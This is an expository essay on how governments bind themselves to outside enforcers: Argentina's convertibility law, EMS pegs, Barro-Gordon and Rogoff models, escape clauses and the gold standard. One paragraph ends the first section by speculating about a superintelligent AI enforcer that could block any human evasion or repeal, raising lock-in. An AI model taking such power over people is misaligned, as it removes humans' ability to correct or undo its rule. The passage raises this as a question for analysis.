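# Tying Hands to External Enforcers and How Nations Exit

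## What it means to bind a nation to an outside authority

A government binds itself to an outside authority when it gives a body it does not control the power to judge its conduct, punish its breaches or make a policy in its place. Governments have done this with foreign currencies, international courts, arbitration tribunals and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign exchange. They usually do so to make a promise believable to people with good reason to doubt it, such as savers who lost their money in the last inflation or foreign companies that fear expropriation.

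Argentina in early 1991 is an example. It had been through more than a decade of high inflation, a hyperinflation that began in late 1989 and several failed stabilizations, and in February prices rose 27 percent in a single month. A finance minister could promise stable prices, but the central bank could still print money whenever the treasury ran short. On 27 March, Congress passed the Convertibility Law. *Ley 23.928, conocida como ley de Convertibilidad* (Congreso Nacional, 1991) required the central bank to sell dollars on demand at 10,000 australes each, to withdraw the australes it received from circulation, and to hold gold and foreign exchange worth at least 100 percent of the monetary base (cash in circulation plus the deposits that banks keep at the central bank). In January 1992 a new currency, the peso, replaced the austral at 10,000 to one, so one peso bought one dollar.

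Anyone holding pesos could test the law by asking for dollars the same day, whereas nobody can check a minister's promise until the inflation figures come in. The Cato Institute's *Argentina's Current Political Economic Crisis* describes this as a property right, with the owner of a peso owning a claim to a dollar. The law also made printing money largely pointless, because people would exchange any pesos they didn't want to hold for dollars, shrinking both the supply of pesos and the reserves. By May monthly inflation was down to 2.8 percent. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF and Argentina, 1991–2001* (2004) credits the arrangement with stopping inflation quickly, and describes its design as a fixed rate with "credible assurances of nonreversibility".

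Those assurances had limits. The reserves could include the Argentine government's own dollar-denominated bonds, so part of the foreign backing was the government's own promise to pay. The law was also an ordinary act of Congress, so a later government could abandon the arrangement, as one did in January 2002 during a default and a deep recession.

Argentina was the *bound party*, meaning the government, nation or group whose future choices a commitment restricts. An *external enforcer* is an authority outside the bound party's control that judges or punishes breaches, or whose policy replaces the bound party's own. Argentina's was the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, whose monetary policy Argentina accepted along with the dollar. *Credibility* is how much others expect the bound party to keep its promise, and interest rates, expected inflation and investment reflect it. *Exit cost*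 is what the bound party loses if it abandons the commitment.

A high exit cost is one reason to believe a promise, but a promise can lose credibility even when exit remains costly. By late 2000, as the Independent Evaluation Office notes, so much of Argentina's economy ran on dollars that leaving would be very expensive. A borrower who earned pesos and owed dollars would owe far more in pesos after a devaluation. Yet within a year depositors were pulling their money out of the banks. They could expect exit even knowing it would be ruinous, because staying had become ruinous too.

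### Why an outsider

A government could in principle bind itself with its own laws, and many do, but it faces a problem economists call time inconsistency. *The Political Economy of Monetary Institutions*, by Bernhard, Broz and Clark, describes this as policymakers' inability to commit credibly to keeping to an announced policy. Delegating the policy helps only if the agent is independent. Alter's *Delegation to international courts and the limits of recontracting political power* cites the political scientist Giandomenico Majone, who argues that an agent who must follow the politician's directions adds nothing to the politician's promise.

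The standard image for a nation binding itself is Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. Alter (2008), in *Delegating to International Courts*, points out that the image fails when a state binds itself by constitutional act, because it can undo the binding by another constitutional act. She therefore calls the binding "somewhat fictitious". An outside authority makes the commitment harder to undo, though seldom impossible, because the government no longer has full control over it.

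The leaders who bind a nation to an outside authority are also often different from those who later resist it. *Why Governments Cede Sovereignty*, an article on regional human rights courts, reviews the theory that newly democratic governments join such courts mainly to constrain successors who might be less democratic and to make reforms harder to reverse. Under this theory, the "self" in self-binding is the state over time, and today's ministers may be constraining their opponents.

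Not every delegation to an outside court binds the state in this way. Alter separates self-binding delegation, in which a state subjects its own lawmaking to judges, from other-binding delegation, in which states use judges to control someone else, such as companies, administrators or international agencies. She examined all twenty international courts then operating and found that other-binding work accounted for most of the growth in their activity since 1990. This matters for any count of how well states obey international courts, because a large share of the rulings require little of the governments that set the courts up. Obedience to those rulings is weak evidence of how governments respond to rulings that go against their interests.

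### The devices

The mildest monetary device is a pegged exchange rate. The central bank promises to keep its currency's value close to that of another currency, and maintains the peg by trading in the market or changing interest rates. The IMF's *Classification of Exchange Rate Arrangements and Monetary Policy Frameworks* sets the margin for a conventional peg at 1 percent either side of the central rate, and specifies that the country does not commit to holding the rate irrevocably.

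*Signaling Virtue or Vulnerability?* describes how several European governments pegged to the deutsche mark in the 1980s and 1990s to import Germany's reputation for low inflation. The phrase "tying one's hands" comes from a paper on those pegs, Giavazzi and Pagano's *The Advantage of Tying One's Hands*, which argued that a peg adds a penalty to inflation. If prices rise faster at home than abroad and the exchange rate cannot fall to compensate, the country's exporters lose sales.

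A currency board is stricter because a law fixes the exchange rate and the issuing authority may create local money only if foreign reserves back it. This leaves little room for monetary policy or emergency lending to banks. Argentina's system worked much like a currency board, though with looser rules on reserves. Dollarization goes further by replacing the national currency with the US dollar, so the government gives up monetary policy entirely and would have to launch a new currency to get it back. Many countries also have *financial dollarization*, in which people write contracts in dollars while the national currency stays in use. Currency boards and dollarization are both *hard pegs*, fixed rates that law or institutions protect. In July 2006 the IMF counted 52 countries with conventional pegs, seven with currency boards and nine that used another country's currency as legal tender.

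In all of these monetary arrangements, the outsider only supplies a policy. The Federal Reserve sets interest rates for the United States. It does not warn a dollarized country that overspends, and it owes that country no relief in a recession. Under a peg or a currency board, people punish weak policy by selling the currency.

A supranational court acts through its judgments. The Court of Justice of the European Union has 27 judges, one from each member state, and cases reach it by two main routes. Most come from national judges who ask what a piece of EU law means, and the answer binds both the judge who asked and other national courts with similar cases. The European Commission, the Union's executive, can also take a member state to court for breaking EU law. According to the Court's *About the Court of Justice*, a state that ignores a first judgment can face a second case and then fines,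 including one that keeps growing until the state complies. A state that fails to enact certain EU laws can be fined at once. The Commission's cases against member states make up less than 5 percent of the docket. National judges, who are officials of the states being bound, do the daily work of enforcement.

Investor-state arbitration lets a foreign company bring a claim against a government before a tribunal, usually because a treaty between the two countries allows it. Many cases go through the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body whose awards bind both sides. ICSID's *Recognition and Enforcement* explains that if a government does not pay, the investor can collect in the courts of any ICSID member state as if the award were a final judgment there. This enforcement covers only the money, so a government that pays can often keep the policy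 the investor objected to. Arbitration therefore compensates investors for breaches more than it prevents them. UNCTAD's *Update on investor–State arbitrations* (2026), from the UN's trade and development body, lists 1,463 known treaty-based cases up to the end of 2025, more than 400 of them filed since 2020.

The IMF enforces its conditions by withholding money that the government has not yet received. It pays most loans in instalments tied to policy. A government may have to take some steps before the first payment, and then meet numerical targets for things like the budget deficit or foreign reserves, which the IMF's Executive Board checks in periodic reviews. If the government misses a target, the Board can stop paying or grant a waiver. Argentina missed its annual deficit targets every year from 1994, and the Board repeatedly granted waivers, so we can't assume that the Board will stop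 paying just because it can.

### Three ways out

A bound party that no longer wants to keep its promise can make an *open exit* through repeal, withdrawal or formal notice, which treaty lawyers call denunciation. Argentina did this when it abandoned convertibility in January 2002, as did Bolivia when it denounced the ICSID Convention in 2007.

*Evasion* keeps a commitment's form while defeating its purpose. A government can do this whenever the rule is narrow enough to get around. In 2001, when the peso was still legally worth a dollar, Argentina's government openly began to pay exporters a subsidy and charge importers a duty. Both equaled the gap between the official rate and the rate the peso would have had if pegged to a mix of dollars and euros. This in effect devalued the peso for importers and exporters, though the official rate did not change.

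*Contestation* means staying in the arrangement while denying part of the enforcer's authority. In May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declared that the EU's Court of Justice had exceeded its powers in a ruling on the European Central Bank's bond purchases, but Germany remained in the Union. States that contest a court's authority typically complain that it has exceeded its mandate. Alter thinks this complaint is rarely justified, and that it fits best where judges have turned a power to supervise others into a power over the states that created the court.

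Some commitments to an outside enforcer last because the bound party has found a way to stop obeying them without openly leaving. Most treaties and many currency arrangements last for decades, so counting only open exits can make outside enforcement look more effective than it is.

### What the evidence can show

Formal models show what follows from a set of assumptions, and small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer. Soffritti and Zanetti (2007), in *The Advantage of Tying One's Hands*, returned to Giavazzi and Pagano's question with a newer model of a small open economy. They compared a peg with two floating regimes: one in which the central bank commits to the best available rule, and one in which it has *discretion*, choosing policy afresh in each period. They first scored each regime by a conventional loss function, in which every period costs

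a·x² + (1 − a)·π²

where x is the gap between output and its natural level, π is inflation and a is the weight on output. On that measure the peg did worse than discretion. They then scored the same regimes by the utility of a representative household, which depends on consumption, hours worked and money holdings, and the peg came first. Giavazzi and Pagano had also favoured the peg, but in a model where the central bank cared only about inflation and monetary policy had no effect on output. A model can tell a government which assumption its case for a peg rests on. It cannot tell the government whether that assumption holds in its own country.

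Experiments can isolate the effect of an outside enforcer by randomly assigning some groups to play a game with one and others to play without one. Any systematic difference in behaviour then comes from the enforcer. But the stakes are usually a few dollars and an hour of the participants' time, and participants do not face elections or bank runs.

Case histories show mechanisms, including some that do not appear in exchange-rate data. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office learned from internal documents and interviews that, after Brazil's currency fell in early 1999, IMF staff had begun to consider how Argentina might leave its peg. They did not raise it with the Argentine government, partly because a leak might have set off the collapse they feared. But no one can rerun a case with one policy changed, and the Office itself calls it extremely difficult to establish what an alternative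 would have produced. Economists who agree on the facts of the Argentine crisis still disagree about whether to blame weak budgets, the rigid exchange rate or shocks from abroad.

Arvai and Duque Gabriel (2024), in *Gains from Commitment*, studied 170 economies from 1950 to 2019 and found that, on average, committing to an exchange-rate peg persistently lowered inflation and raised growth, with larger benefits for countries that had poor credibility to begin with. A standing problem with such averages is the *selection effect*, in which a commitment gets credit for good behaviour because the countries that sign up would have behaved well anyway. Suppose a country elects a government that is determined to balance its budget and also adopts a peg. If inflation then falls, a simple comparison with countries that did not peg attributes the whole fall to the peg, although some of it resulted from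 the change of government.

Selection can also make outside enforcers look worse than they are. Governments go to the IMF when they are already in trouble, so a plain comparison makes IMF programmes look harmful even if they help. Exit distorts comparisons of exchange-rate regimes too. The IMF classifies regimes by what countries do rather than what they announce, so a country whose peg collapses moves into another category. Researchers who don't allow for this may count the chaos after a failed peg against floating rates and judge pegs only by the ones that survived.

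All four kinds of evidence bear on whether outside enforcement holds when a promise becomes painful to keep. A promise that is easy to keep needs no enforcer. Enforcement is tested when the bound party would gain by breaking its word and has to weigh that gain against what it would lose by leaving. Every enforcer described above leaves the bound party able to make that comparison, and to repeal, evade or contest the commitment if the gain looks larger.

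A *superintelligent enforcer*, an AI system far more capable than humans that holds the power to enforce a rule against them, could perhaps detect every evasion and block every repeal. A promise under such an enforcer might survive conditions that no currency board could. But a badly drafted promise would survive too, which raises the prospect of lock-in, an event that makes some feature of the long-term future very hard to change. It is therefore unclear whether the answer drawn from currencies, courts and loans would still apply if humanity were the bound party and could not outwit or outlast the enforcer.

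## The economic theory of giving up discretion

Economists who wanted governments to follow monetary rules long had trouble answering the objection that a government with discretion can choose any good policy a rule would prescribe, and can still choose something else when circumstances change. Stanley Fischer wrote in a 1988 survey of the debate that discretion had seemed to dominate rules until 1977. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) changed that by showing that a government free to pick the best policy at every moment can end up with worse results than one that is not.

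One example is a flood plain where nobody should build. The government can announce that it will never protect houses there with dams and levees, but once houses existed, it would want to protect them. People expect it to give in, so they build, and the army engineers then put up the levees. Patents raise the same problem. Once a product has been invented, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but if the government did this every time, there would soon be few new inventions.

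In both examples, people act first, based on what they expect the government to do later. When the government then chooses, it can no longer influence their decisions, so it ignores how expectations of its policy shaped them. The result is time inconsistency, in which the policy a government rightly announces today stops being its best choice once others have acted on the announcement. Kydland and Prescott point out that their policymaker considers the entire future, so short-sightedness is not the cause. The policymaker lacks a way to make its successors consider how expectations of their policies affect people now. Stokey notes in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (2003) that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, so it doesn't depend on greed or conflicting interests either.

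### The inflation bias

In the monetary version, people agree wages and lend money before they know what inflation will be. If prices then rise faster than they expected, real wages fall, firms produce more, and the government's debts shrink in real terms. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) estimates that one extra percentage point of surprise inflation would have cut the real value of US public debt in 1981 by about $10 billion, more than the Federal Reserve earned from creating money that year. Even a responsible government can want surprise inflation, because it raises output, which taxes and unemployment benefits may be keeping below the level that would be best for everyone.

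A common form of the model gives the government this loss to minimize:

L = ½π² + ½λ(π − πᵉ − k)²

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, k is how far above normal the government wants output to be, and λ is the weight it puts on output. Output rises above normal only by the inflation surprise, π − πᵉ. Let λ be 0.5 and k be 4.

Under discretion, the government chooses π after people have formed their expectations, so it treats πᵉ as fixed. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives π + λ(π − πᵉ − k) = 0, and therefore

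π = λ(πᵉ + k)/(1 + λ) = (πᵉ + 4)/3.

If people expect no inflation, the government's best choice is inflation of 1.33 percent. But people can work this out. If they expect 1.33, the government will choose 1.78, and if they expect 1.78, it will choose 1.93. Expected and chosen inflation are equal only at 2 percent, or λk in general. Since nobody is surprised at that rate, output stays at its normal level, and the loss is ½(2²) + ½(0.5)(4²) = 6.

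If people believed a rule of zero inflation and the government kept it, output would also be normal, and the loss would be only 4. The extra inflation under discretion therefore doesn't raise output. But once people expect zero inflation, the government can reduce its loss further, to 2.67, by choosing inflation of 1.33.

| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 2 | 2 | 6 |
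| Zero-inflation rule, believed and kept | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Zero-inflation rule, believed and broken | 0 | 1.33 | 2.67 |

Barro and Gordon call the gain from breaking the rule the temptation. Here it is 4 − 2.67 = 1.33, so the rule holds only if the penalty for breaking it is at least 1.33. A smaller penalty is worse than none. If the penalty were 1, the government would break the rule and people would expect it to, so inflation would return to 2 and the government would lose 6 plus the penalty.

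Barro and Gordon rely on reputation to punish a government that breaks its rule. People then expect discretionary inflation in the next period, which, with the numbers above, raises the government's loss in that period from 4 to 6. The extra loss of 2 is enough to deter a government from taking a gain of 1.33 today if it values next period's losses at least two-thirds as much as today's. A moderately patient government would then need no outside enforcer. Barro and Gordon are less hopeful because they assume that the benefit of surprise inflation rises linearly with its size. The later punishment is then exactly as large as the temptation, so any discounting of the future makes it too small, and reputation can support only a rule that allows some inflation. It is hard to know which version describes a particular government, so theory alone cannot establish that a country needs outside help.

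### The domestic answer

A government can also hand the decision to someone who minds inflation more than it does. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who puts "too large" a weight on stabilizing inflation. In the example, a banker with a λ of 0.25 would deliver inflation of 1 percent and reduce society's loss, measured by its own λ of 0.5, from 6 to 4.5. A banker who cared only about inflation would reduce the loss to 4. Rogoff does not recommend this, because real economies suffer shocks and such a banker would do nothing to protect employment. His ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

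*Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* later proposed a way to reduce this drawback. The central bank would put the same weight on output as society does, but its inflation target would be lower than the rate society wants. In one example, a bank told to aim for −2 percent would deliver zero. It would also respond to shocks as society would like, provided the effects of a shock on output don't persist.

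All of this assumes that the government leaves the bank alone. Once people have set their wages, the government would prefer more inflation than the banker will allow, and it may have the power to overrule the banker. In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems* (December 1986), Rogoff considered the objection that a central bank is therefore a "mere veil" for the government. He replied that legislatures are slow. A law protecting the bank need only last longer than the wage contracts in force, and committees and debates can delay repeal for that long. He admitted that the delay needs explaining, since a unanimous legislature would have no reason to delay itself. The bank's independence may therefore depend on whether people who lose from inflation, such as creditors, have enough votes to obstruct a change in the law.

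### The external answer

The European Monetary System (EMS) began in 1979. Its members fixed their exchange rates against one another and changed them from time to time in "realignments". In practice, Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, set monetary policy for the group. Wages and prices rose faster in Denmark and Italy than in Germany, so between 1978 and 1986 Denmark lost 9 percent of its competitiveness relative to Germany and Italy lost 11 percent, despite several devaluations. Giavazzi and Pagano (1988) asked why a country with high inflation would join a system that made its exporters less competitive.

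Their answer is that the damage to exporters is what makes the promise believable. In their model the government cares about three things, and at each moment its welfare is

hq + c(π − πᵉ) − (a/2)π²

where q is the competitiveness of its exporters, h is the value of that competitiveness, c is the benefit of surprise inflation and a is the cost of inflation. Outside the EMS the exchange rate falls to offset any inflation, so q doesn't depend on policy and the government chooses inflation of c/a. Inside, each point of inflation makes exports dearer until the next realignment. If realignments never came, inflation would settle at (c − h/ρ)/a, where ρ is the rate at which the government discounts the future. Workers and firms know about the penalty too, so they expect less inflation and build less of it into wages.

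A government can gain by exposing itself to a penalty, even if it will incur part of it, as the earlier example shows. With a charge of 1 for each point of inflation, equilibrium inflation falls from 2 to 1, and the total loss, including the charge, falls from 6 to 5.5. With a charge of 2 per point, inflation is zero, the government incurs no charge, and the loss is 4. The gain here is half the square of the fall in inflation. Giavazzi and Pagano likewise find that with permanently fixed rates the gain is proportional to the square of the fall in inflation, so countries with little discipline of their own have the most to gain from a strict system.

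The discipline depends on long gaps between realignments. In the model, inflation is lowest just after a realignment and climbs to its peak just before the next, when exporters will soon get relief. *The Exchange Rate Question in Europe* likewise argues that, in practice, the EMS would be no different from a crawling peg, in which the exchange rate moves with prices, if countries could devalue as soon as inflation hurt their exporters.

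A country that keeps losing competitiveness runs trade deficits and eventually exhausts its reserves. Giavazzi and Pagano show that permanent membership therefore requires each realignment to include a devaluation large enough to produce temporary surpluses, and that the government must have no influence over its size. If higher inflation led to a larger devaluation, the penalty for inflating would disappear. Even then, a government with a weak enough motive to inflate does better outside, because it would suffer the discipline with little credibility problem to solve.

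The EMS never granted such large devaluations, so Giavazzi and Pagano also considered the case where everyone knows membership will end when the reserves run out. They found that a country is still better off as a member while membership lasts.

### Why believe the peg?

A government that can break a promise about inflation can also break one about its exchange rate. Giavazzi and Pagano don't really explain why the second promise is safer, because their model assumes that the government doesn't control the dates or terms of realignments. Giavazzi and Giovannini (1990), in *Can the European Monetary System be Copied Outside Europe?*, acknowledged that economists had no accepted explanation. They proposed that the exchange rate promise was safer because leaving the EMS meant putting the whole European Community at risk.

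The Community's common farm market was the main link. Brussels set a single price for each product and converted it into national currencies, so a devaluation could upset farm trade across the continent. After France devalued and Germany revalued in 1969, the Community had to suspend free trade in cereals. By 1974 a German farmer exporting butter to Italy received a subsidy of 28.3 percent of the price to offset currency movements. Farming still took 73 percent of the Community's budget in 1985. A finance minister considering leaving the exchange-rate system therefore had to think about the common farm market as well as exporters' profits.

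This explains why the system might have worked in Europe. Giavazzi and Giovannini argued in a 1988 working paper that it could not be copied outside Europe, because the United States, Europe and Japan share no comparable institutions that would make exchange-rate targets credible among them. Rogoff had suggested more generally in 1986 that a society might strengthen a monetary rule by linking it to its other commitments. On this view, much of a peg's credibility comes from whatever else the government would lose by abandoning it.

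The evidence for imported credibility was also weaker than the theory predicted. In theory, workers would lower their wage demands as soon as a country joined the EMS. Inflation in Italy did fall, from 13.9 percent in 1978 to 5.5 percent in 1987, but in Britain, which stayed out, it fell from 11.3 to 4.0 percent. Giavazzi and Giovannini estimated how wages, prices and output had behaved before the EMS and looked for when price inflation fell persistently below what those patterns predicted. This happened in 1982 in Ireland, 1983 in France and 1985 in Italy, years after the system began and close to major changes in domestic policy. In March 1983 the French government, facing a large external deficit and heavy selling of the franc, froze spending, raised taxes and tightened credit. It told voters that this was necessary to stay in the EMS, and tied EMS membership to membership of the Community.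 Giavazzi and Giovannini conclude that the system may have helped mainly by giving governments a justification for unpopular policies.

In a comment published with Giavazzi and Pagano's paper, David Begg asked why a country would rely on the EMS for discipline when it could appoint Rogoff's conservative central banker. The best reply is probably Rogoff's worry that a government can overrule a central bank it created. Italy's parliament could rewrite the law governing the Bank of Italy, but it had no such power over the Bundesbank. Parliament could still take Italy out of the EMS, however, so the argument depends on how much leaving would hurt the country.

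A different objection concerns which governments would choose a fixed exchange rate. Milesi-Ferretti (1993), in *The Disadvantage of Tying Their Hands*, observes that a party gains votes when people trust it more than its opponent on an important issue. A government known for hating inflation benefits from voters' fear of what the opposition would do. A fixed exchange rate would remove that fear and so give voters one less reason to re-elect the government. A government with an inflationary reputation has the opposite incentive, since a peg would remove its disadvantage with voters.

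In Milesi-Ferretti's model, the inflation-averse party also has a reason to peg if it expects to lose the election, because a peg can bind its successor. The argument does not contradict Giavazzi and Pagano's economics, since a peg could lower inflation and still be a bad election strategy. But it complicates the selection effect. If the governments that peg are often the ones voters distrust on inflation, a simple comparison could make pegs look less effective than they are.

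### Tying hands and sinking costs

Governments sometimes try to prove they are serious by accepting a loss. Whether this binds them depends on when the loss comes. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make threats and promises believable to other states. A leader who *ties hands* sets up a penalty for breaking the commitment, for example by making a public pledge so that voters will punish any retreat from it. A leader who *sinks costs* spends money at the outset, for example by mobilizing troops, and cannot recover it whatever happens next.

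In the inflation model, only tying hands changes the temptation to inflate. Suppose a government spends the equivalent of 1.33 on a grand gesture before promising zero inflation. Once people believe the promise, the government still gains 1.33 by breaking it, because the money is already spent whether or not it keeps its word. The gesture can help only by revealing what kind of government it is, and only if a government that secretly planned to inflate would have found the gesture too expensive. A penalty of 1.33 for breaking the promise removes the gain, and a government that keeps its promise never pays it.

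Real commitments often sink costs and tie hands at the same time. Slantchev argues that military actions do this, and monetary reforms can too. A country that dollarizes pays at once to acquire the dollars, but pays to launch a new currency only if it leaves. If the government later changes its mind, only the cost of leaving helps to keep it dollarized.

### What the models assume about the enforcer

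In Giavazzi and Pagano's model, the external enforcer is a fixed timetable of realignments and a fixed set of terms. It never bargains, makes exceptions or loses interest, and its penalty is public knowledge. Germany, the real enforcer, had its own interests. Giavazzi and Giovannini write that a country in its position "exports reputation and imports inflation", since its partners' rising prices feed into its own while exchange rates are fixed. They think Germany accepted this because the system kept its neighbours' currencies from falling too far behind the mark when the dollar fell. Between 1969 and 1973, the mark rose 25 percent against the dollar and Germany's overall competitiveness worsened by 18.6 percent. Between 1985 and 1987, the mark rose 27 percent but competitiveness worsened by only 9 percent. An enforcer that takes part for such reasons may change its terms if those reasons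 change.

The models also assume that the enforcer has roughly the right goals. A country that pegs to the mark gets whatever inflation the Bundesbank chooses, which is an improvement only if the Bundesbank chooses well and its choices suit the country.

Exit gets the least attention. In a footnote, Giavazzi and Pagano rule out a government suddenly leaving the EMS and inflating without incurring the penalty, arguing that it could hardly do so by surprise. Their penalty also applies only to members, so a government that leaves no longer faces it. Something else has to deter exit, and it has to be strong enough to work in bad times as well as good ones.

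In the inflation example, the temptation to abandon a zero-inflation rule is (πᵉ + k)²/12, which is 1.33 when people trust the government and k is 4. If a recession raises k to 6, the temptation rises to 3. It also rises to 3 if k stays at 4 but people stop trusting the government and expect 2 percent inflation. This illustrates how an attack on a currency can cause a devaluation that would not otherwise have happened, as Eichengreen and Wyplosz (1993) argue. An exit cost of 2 would keep a trusted government to the rule in normal times but would be too low in either of these cases.

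## Escape clauses and contingent rules

A rule that allows no exceptions prevents needless inflation, but it also prevents a government from responding to an emergency. How much this matters depends on how bad emergencies get. Suppose that in the inflation example a slump can pull output u below normal, while a boom makes u negative. The government sees u before it chooses inflation, but people have to set wages without knowing it. The loss is then

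L = ½π² + ½λ(π − πᵉ − k − u)²

Let λ again be 0.5 and k be 4, and let slumps and booms cancel out over time. The average loss is 4 + σ²/4 under a zero-inflation rule and 6 + σ²/6 under discretion, where σ is the standard deviation of u. The rule lowers the average loss by 2 by ending the inflation that people would otherwise expect, but raises it by σ²/12 because the government can no longer soften slumps. If σ is above about 4.9, the government does better with no rule.

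An *escape clause* is a provision that permits departure from a commitment in stated circumstances. It is meant to keep most of the commitment's benefits while avoiding some of its drawbacks.

### The price of an override

Robert Flood and Peter Isard, in *Monetary Policy Strategies* (1989), studied a government that follows a simple rule in normal times and uses discretion when a shock is unusually large. The difficulty is that a government free to decide what counts as unusual will find emergencies everywhere. A fixed cost for overriding the rule, C, can discourage this. The government then overrides only when

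λ²(πᵉ + k + u)² / 2(1 + λ) > C

The left side is what the government saves by choosing inflation freely. With the numbers above, it equals (πᵉ + 4 + u)²/12. If people expect no inflation, the government overrides the rule in any slump deeper than 2 when C is 3, and only in slumps deeper than 8 when C is 12.

Susanne Lohmann (1992) applied the idea to Rogoff's conservative central banker, whom the government can overrule at a cost. To avoid being overruled, the banker moves toward the government's preferred policy in extreme conditions. As *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* notes, policy then responds proportionately more strongly to large disturbances than to small ones. This reduces the main drawback of Rogoff's banker, who would otherwise do too little in a deep recession.

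C is a kind of exit cost, and in these models the highest exit cost is not always the best. Governments seem to agree. According to *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992), a key reason policymakers avoid strong commitments is the cost of going back on them.

It also matters who bears the penalty. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, argues that it must fall on the policymaker personally, as a loss of political capital or a cut in salary would. A policymaker deciding whether to devalue ignores that the possibility of devaluation has already raised everyone's wage demands. A personal penalty can make up for this, but one that falls on the whole country cannot by itself produce the best rule.

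### Gold in wartime

Before 1914, many governments promised to exchange their currency for a fixed weight of gold. *The Gold Standard as a Rule* (Bordo and Kydland, 1992) argues that the public understood this promise to have an exception. A government could stop paying gold during a major war, provided it resumed at the old price once the war and a period of adjustment were over.

The exception let governments spread the cost of a war over many years. Paying for it entirely from current taxes would have required very high rates just when the country most needed people to work and invest. A government that suspended gold payments could print money and sell bonds, and lenders would pay a good price for the bonds if they expected to get gold later. But the promise to return to gold was itself time-inconsistent, because once lenders had handed over their money, the government could gain by returning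 late or at a lower value. Bordo and Kydland therefore count any delay beyond the understood period as discretion.

Britain used the escape clause in February 1797, when fear of a French invasion led people to withdraw gold from the banks and the government allowed the Bank of England to stop paying it out. People expected the suspension to last a few months. An 1803 act required it to end six months after a definitive peace treaty, but when the wars with France ended in 1815, the Bank kept asking for more time. Parliament set a timetable in 1819, and the Bank was again paying gold at the old price in 1821. Farmers and Birmingham manufacturers, hurt by falling prices, had wanted a cheaper pound.

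Bordo and Kydland regard the postponements of gold payments after 1815 as breaches of the rule, but think the eventual return to gold shows that keeping the rule mattered most. Contemporaries were less sure that a return would come. The paper pound lost value when the war went badly, as in 1809, and in 1816 some of the Bank's shareholders worried that gold payments would never resume.

France was in a weaker position than Britain. Bordo and White (1990), in *British and French Finance During the Napoleonic Wars*, explain that France had ruined its reputation with lenders before and during the Revolution, and had recently gone through hyperinflation. Borrowing would have been extremely expensive, so Napoleon's government relied on taxes. Britain could safely suspend its rule because people had trusted it to keep the rule before.

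Britain's second suspension of gold convertibility began in 1914. Britain formally stayed on gold until March 1919, but the authorities prevented people from converting their money into gold. An official committee recommended in 1918 that Britain return at the old rate of $4.867 to the pound, and the Bank of England began pushing prices down in early 1920. The pound was close to the old rate by December 1922, but France and Belgium then occupied Germany's Ruhr region, and the government delayed the return. Winston Churchill, the chancellor, announced it in April 1925. John Maynard Keynes opposed the old rate itself, while most other critics objected to the falling prices needed to reach it.

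Bordo and Kydland suggest that Britain's return to gold in 1821, as promised, may have helped it to pay for more of the First World War with debt and paper money. But the second return lasted only until 1931, so a government can honour an escape clause in full and still be unable to keep to the rule afterwards.

No outside judge enforced the gold standard's rules. Bordo and Kydland see the gold standard mainly as a domestic commitment that rested on reputation and, in some countries, on law. Sweden could change its gold laws only if parliament passed the same decision twice, with an election in between. Other countries had a further reason to keep the rule because London dominated finance and they wanted to trade and borrow there. The gold standard is therefore better evidence about how to write an exception than about how well an external enforcer would police one.

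### When a clause is safe

The gold standard's exception for wars had three useful features. Everyone could see whether there was a war, so a government could not invent the emergency. Governments also rarely went to war to stop paying gold, whereas an exception for overspending would have rewarded the behaviour the rule was meant to prevent. And people expected the government to resume paying gold at the old price, so a suspension did not have to raise the inflation they expected in the long run.

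The United States began issuing paper money called greenbacks in 1862, during the Civil War, and did not resume gold payments until 1879. Bordo and Kydland cite studies that measured investors' expectations by comparing the interest on bonds payable in greenbacks with the interest on bonds payable in gold. The greenback bonds paid less, which makes sense only if investors expected greenbacks to rise in value.

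*Monetary Policy Regimes, the Gold Standard, and the Great Depression* concludes that the contingent rule worked for Britain, France and the United States. But these were rich countries at the centre of the system, and lenders might have trusted them under other rules too.

In theory, a clause covering more kinds of emergency would do better, since wars are not the only large shocks. But Bordo and Kydland warn that each addition makes the rule harder to understand and gives the public more reason to doubt that the government means to keep it. They think a practical rule may include only the most important exception.

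### How a clause can bring on a crisis

Obstfeld objects that an escape clause can cause the emergency it was meant to address. As in the earlier inflation example, lost trust, like a slump, tempts a government to break its rule.

Suppose that a slump of depth 8 comes one year in ten, the other nine years are normal, and politicians lose 3 from an override while the public loses nothing. If people expect overrides only in slumps, they expect average inflation of 0.41 percent. The temptation in a normal year is then 1.62, which is less than 3, so the government keeps the rule. But if people expect an override every year, expected inflation is 2.4 percent and the temptation in a normal year rises to 3.41, which is more than 3, so the government overrides the rule every year, as people expected.

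| | Expected inflation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 0 | 7.2 |
| Overrides only in slumps | 0.41 | 6.95 |
| Overrides every year | 2.4 | 9.6 |

The clause offers a small improvement over the strict rule but risks a much larger loss. Raising the cost to 5 would remove the bad outcome here, because slumps are so much deeper than normal years. But when shocks come in all sizes, a cost high enough to prevent needless overrides will also prevent some useful ones. Obstfeld adds that nobody knows enough about the economy to set the cost precisely.

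In one of his examples, the government offsets three-quarters of any shock to employment. The same devaluation cost then allows three outcomes, in which the chance of devaluation in any period is about 13, 83 or 99 percent. The first is slightly better than a permanently fixed exchange rate, and the other two are far worse. In another example, with a smaller temptation and a government less willing to accommodate shocks, only the good outcome is possible. The clause is therefore most reliable for governments that already had little trouble being believed.

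Expecting a devaluation that never comes also does damage. Workers demand higher wages to protect themselves, and if the exchange rate holds, firms cannot afford to employ as many of them. Obstfeld thought this probably described Italy in the EMS. In 1989 Italian unemployment was 12.0 percent, against a European Community average of 9.6 percent, and labour costs per unit of output rose more than twice as fast as the average. He acknowledged that Italy's large public debt could explain part of its trouble.

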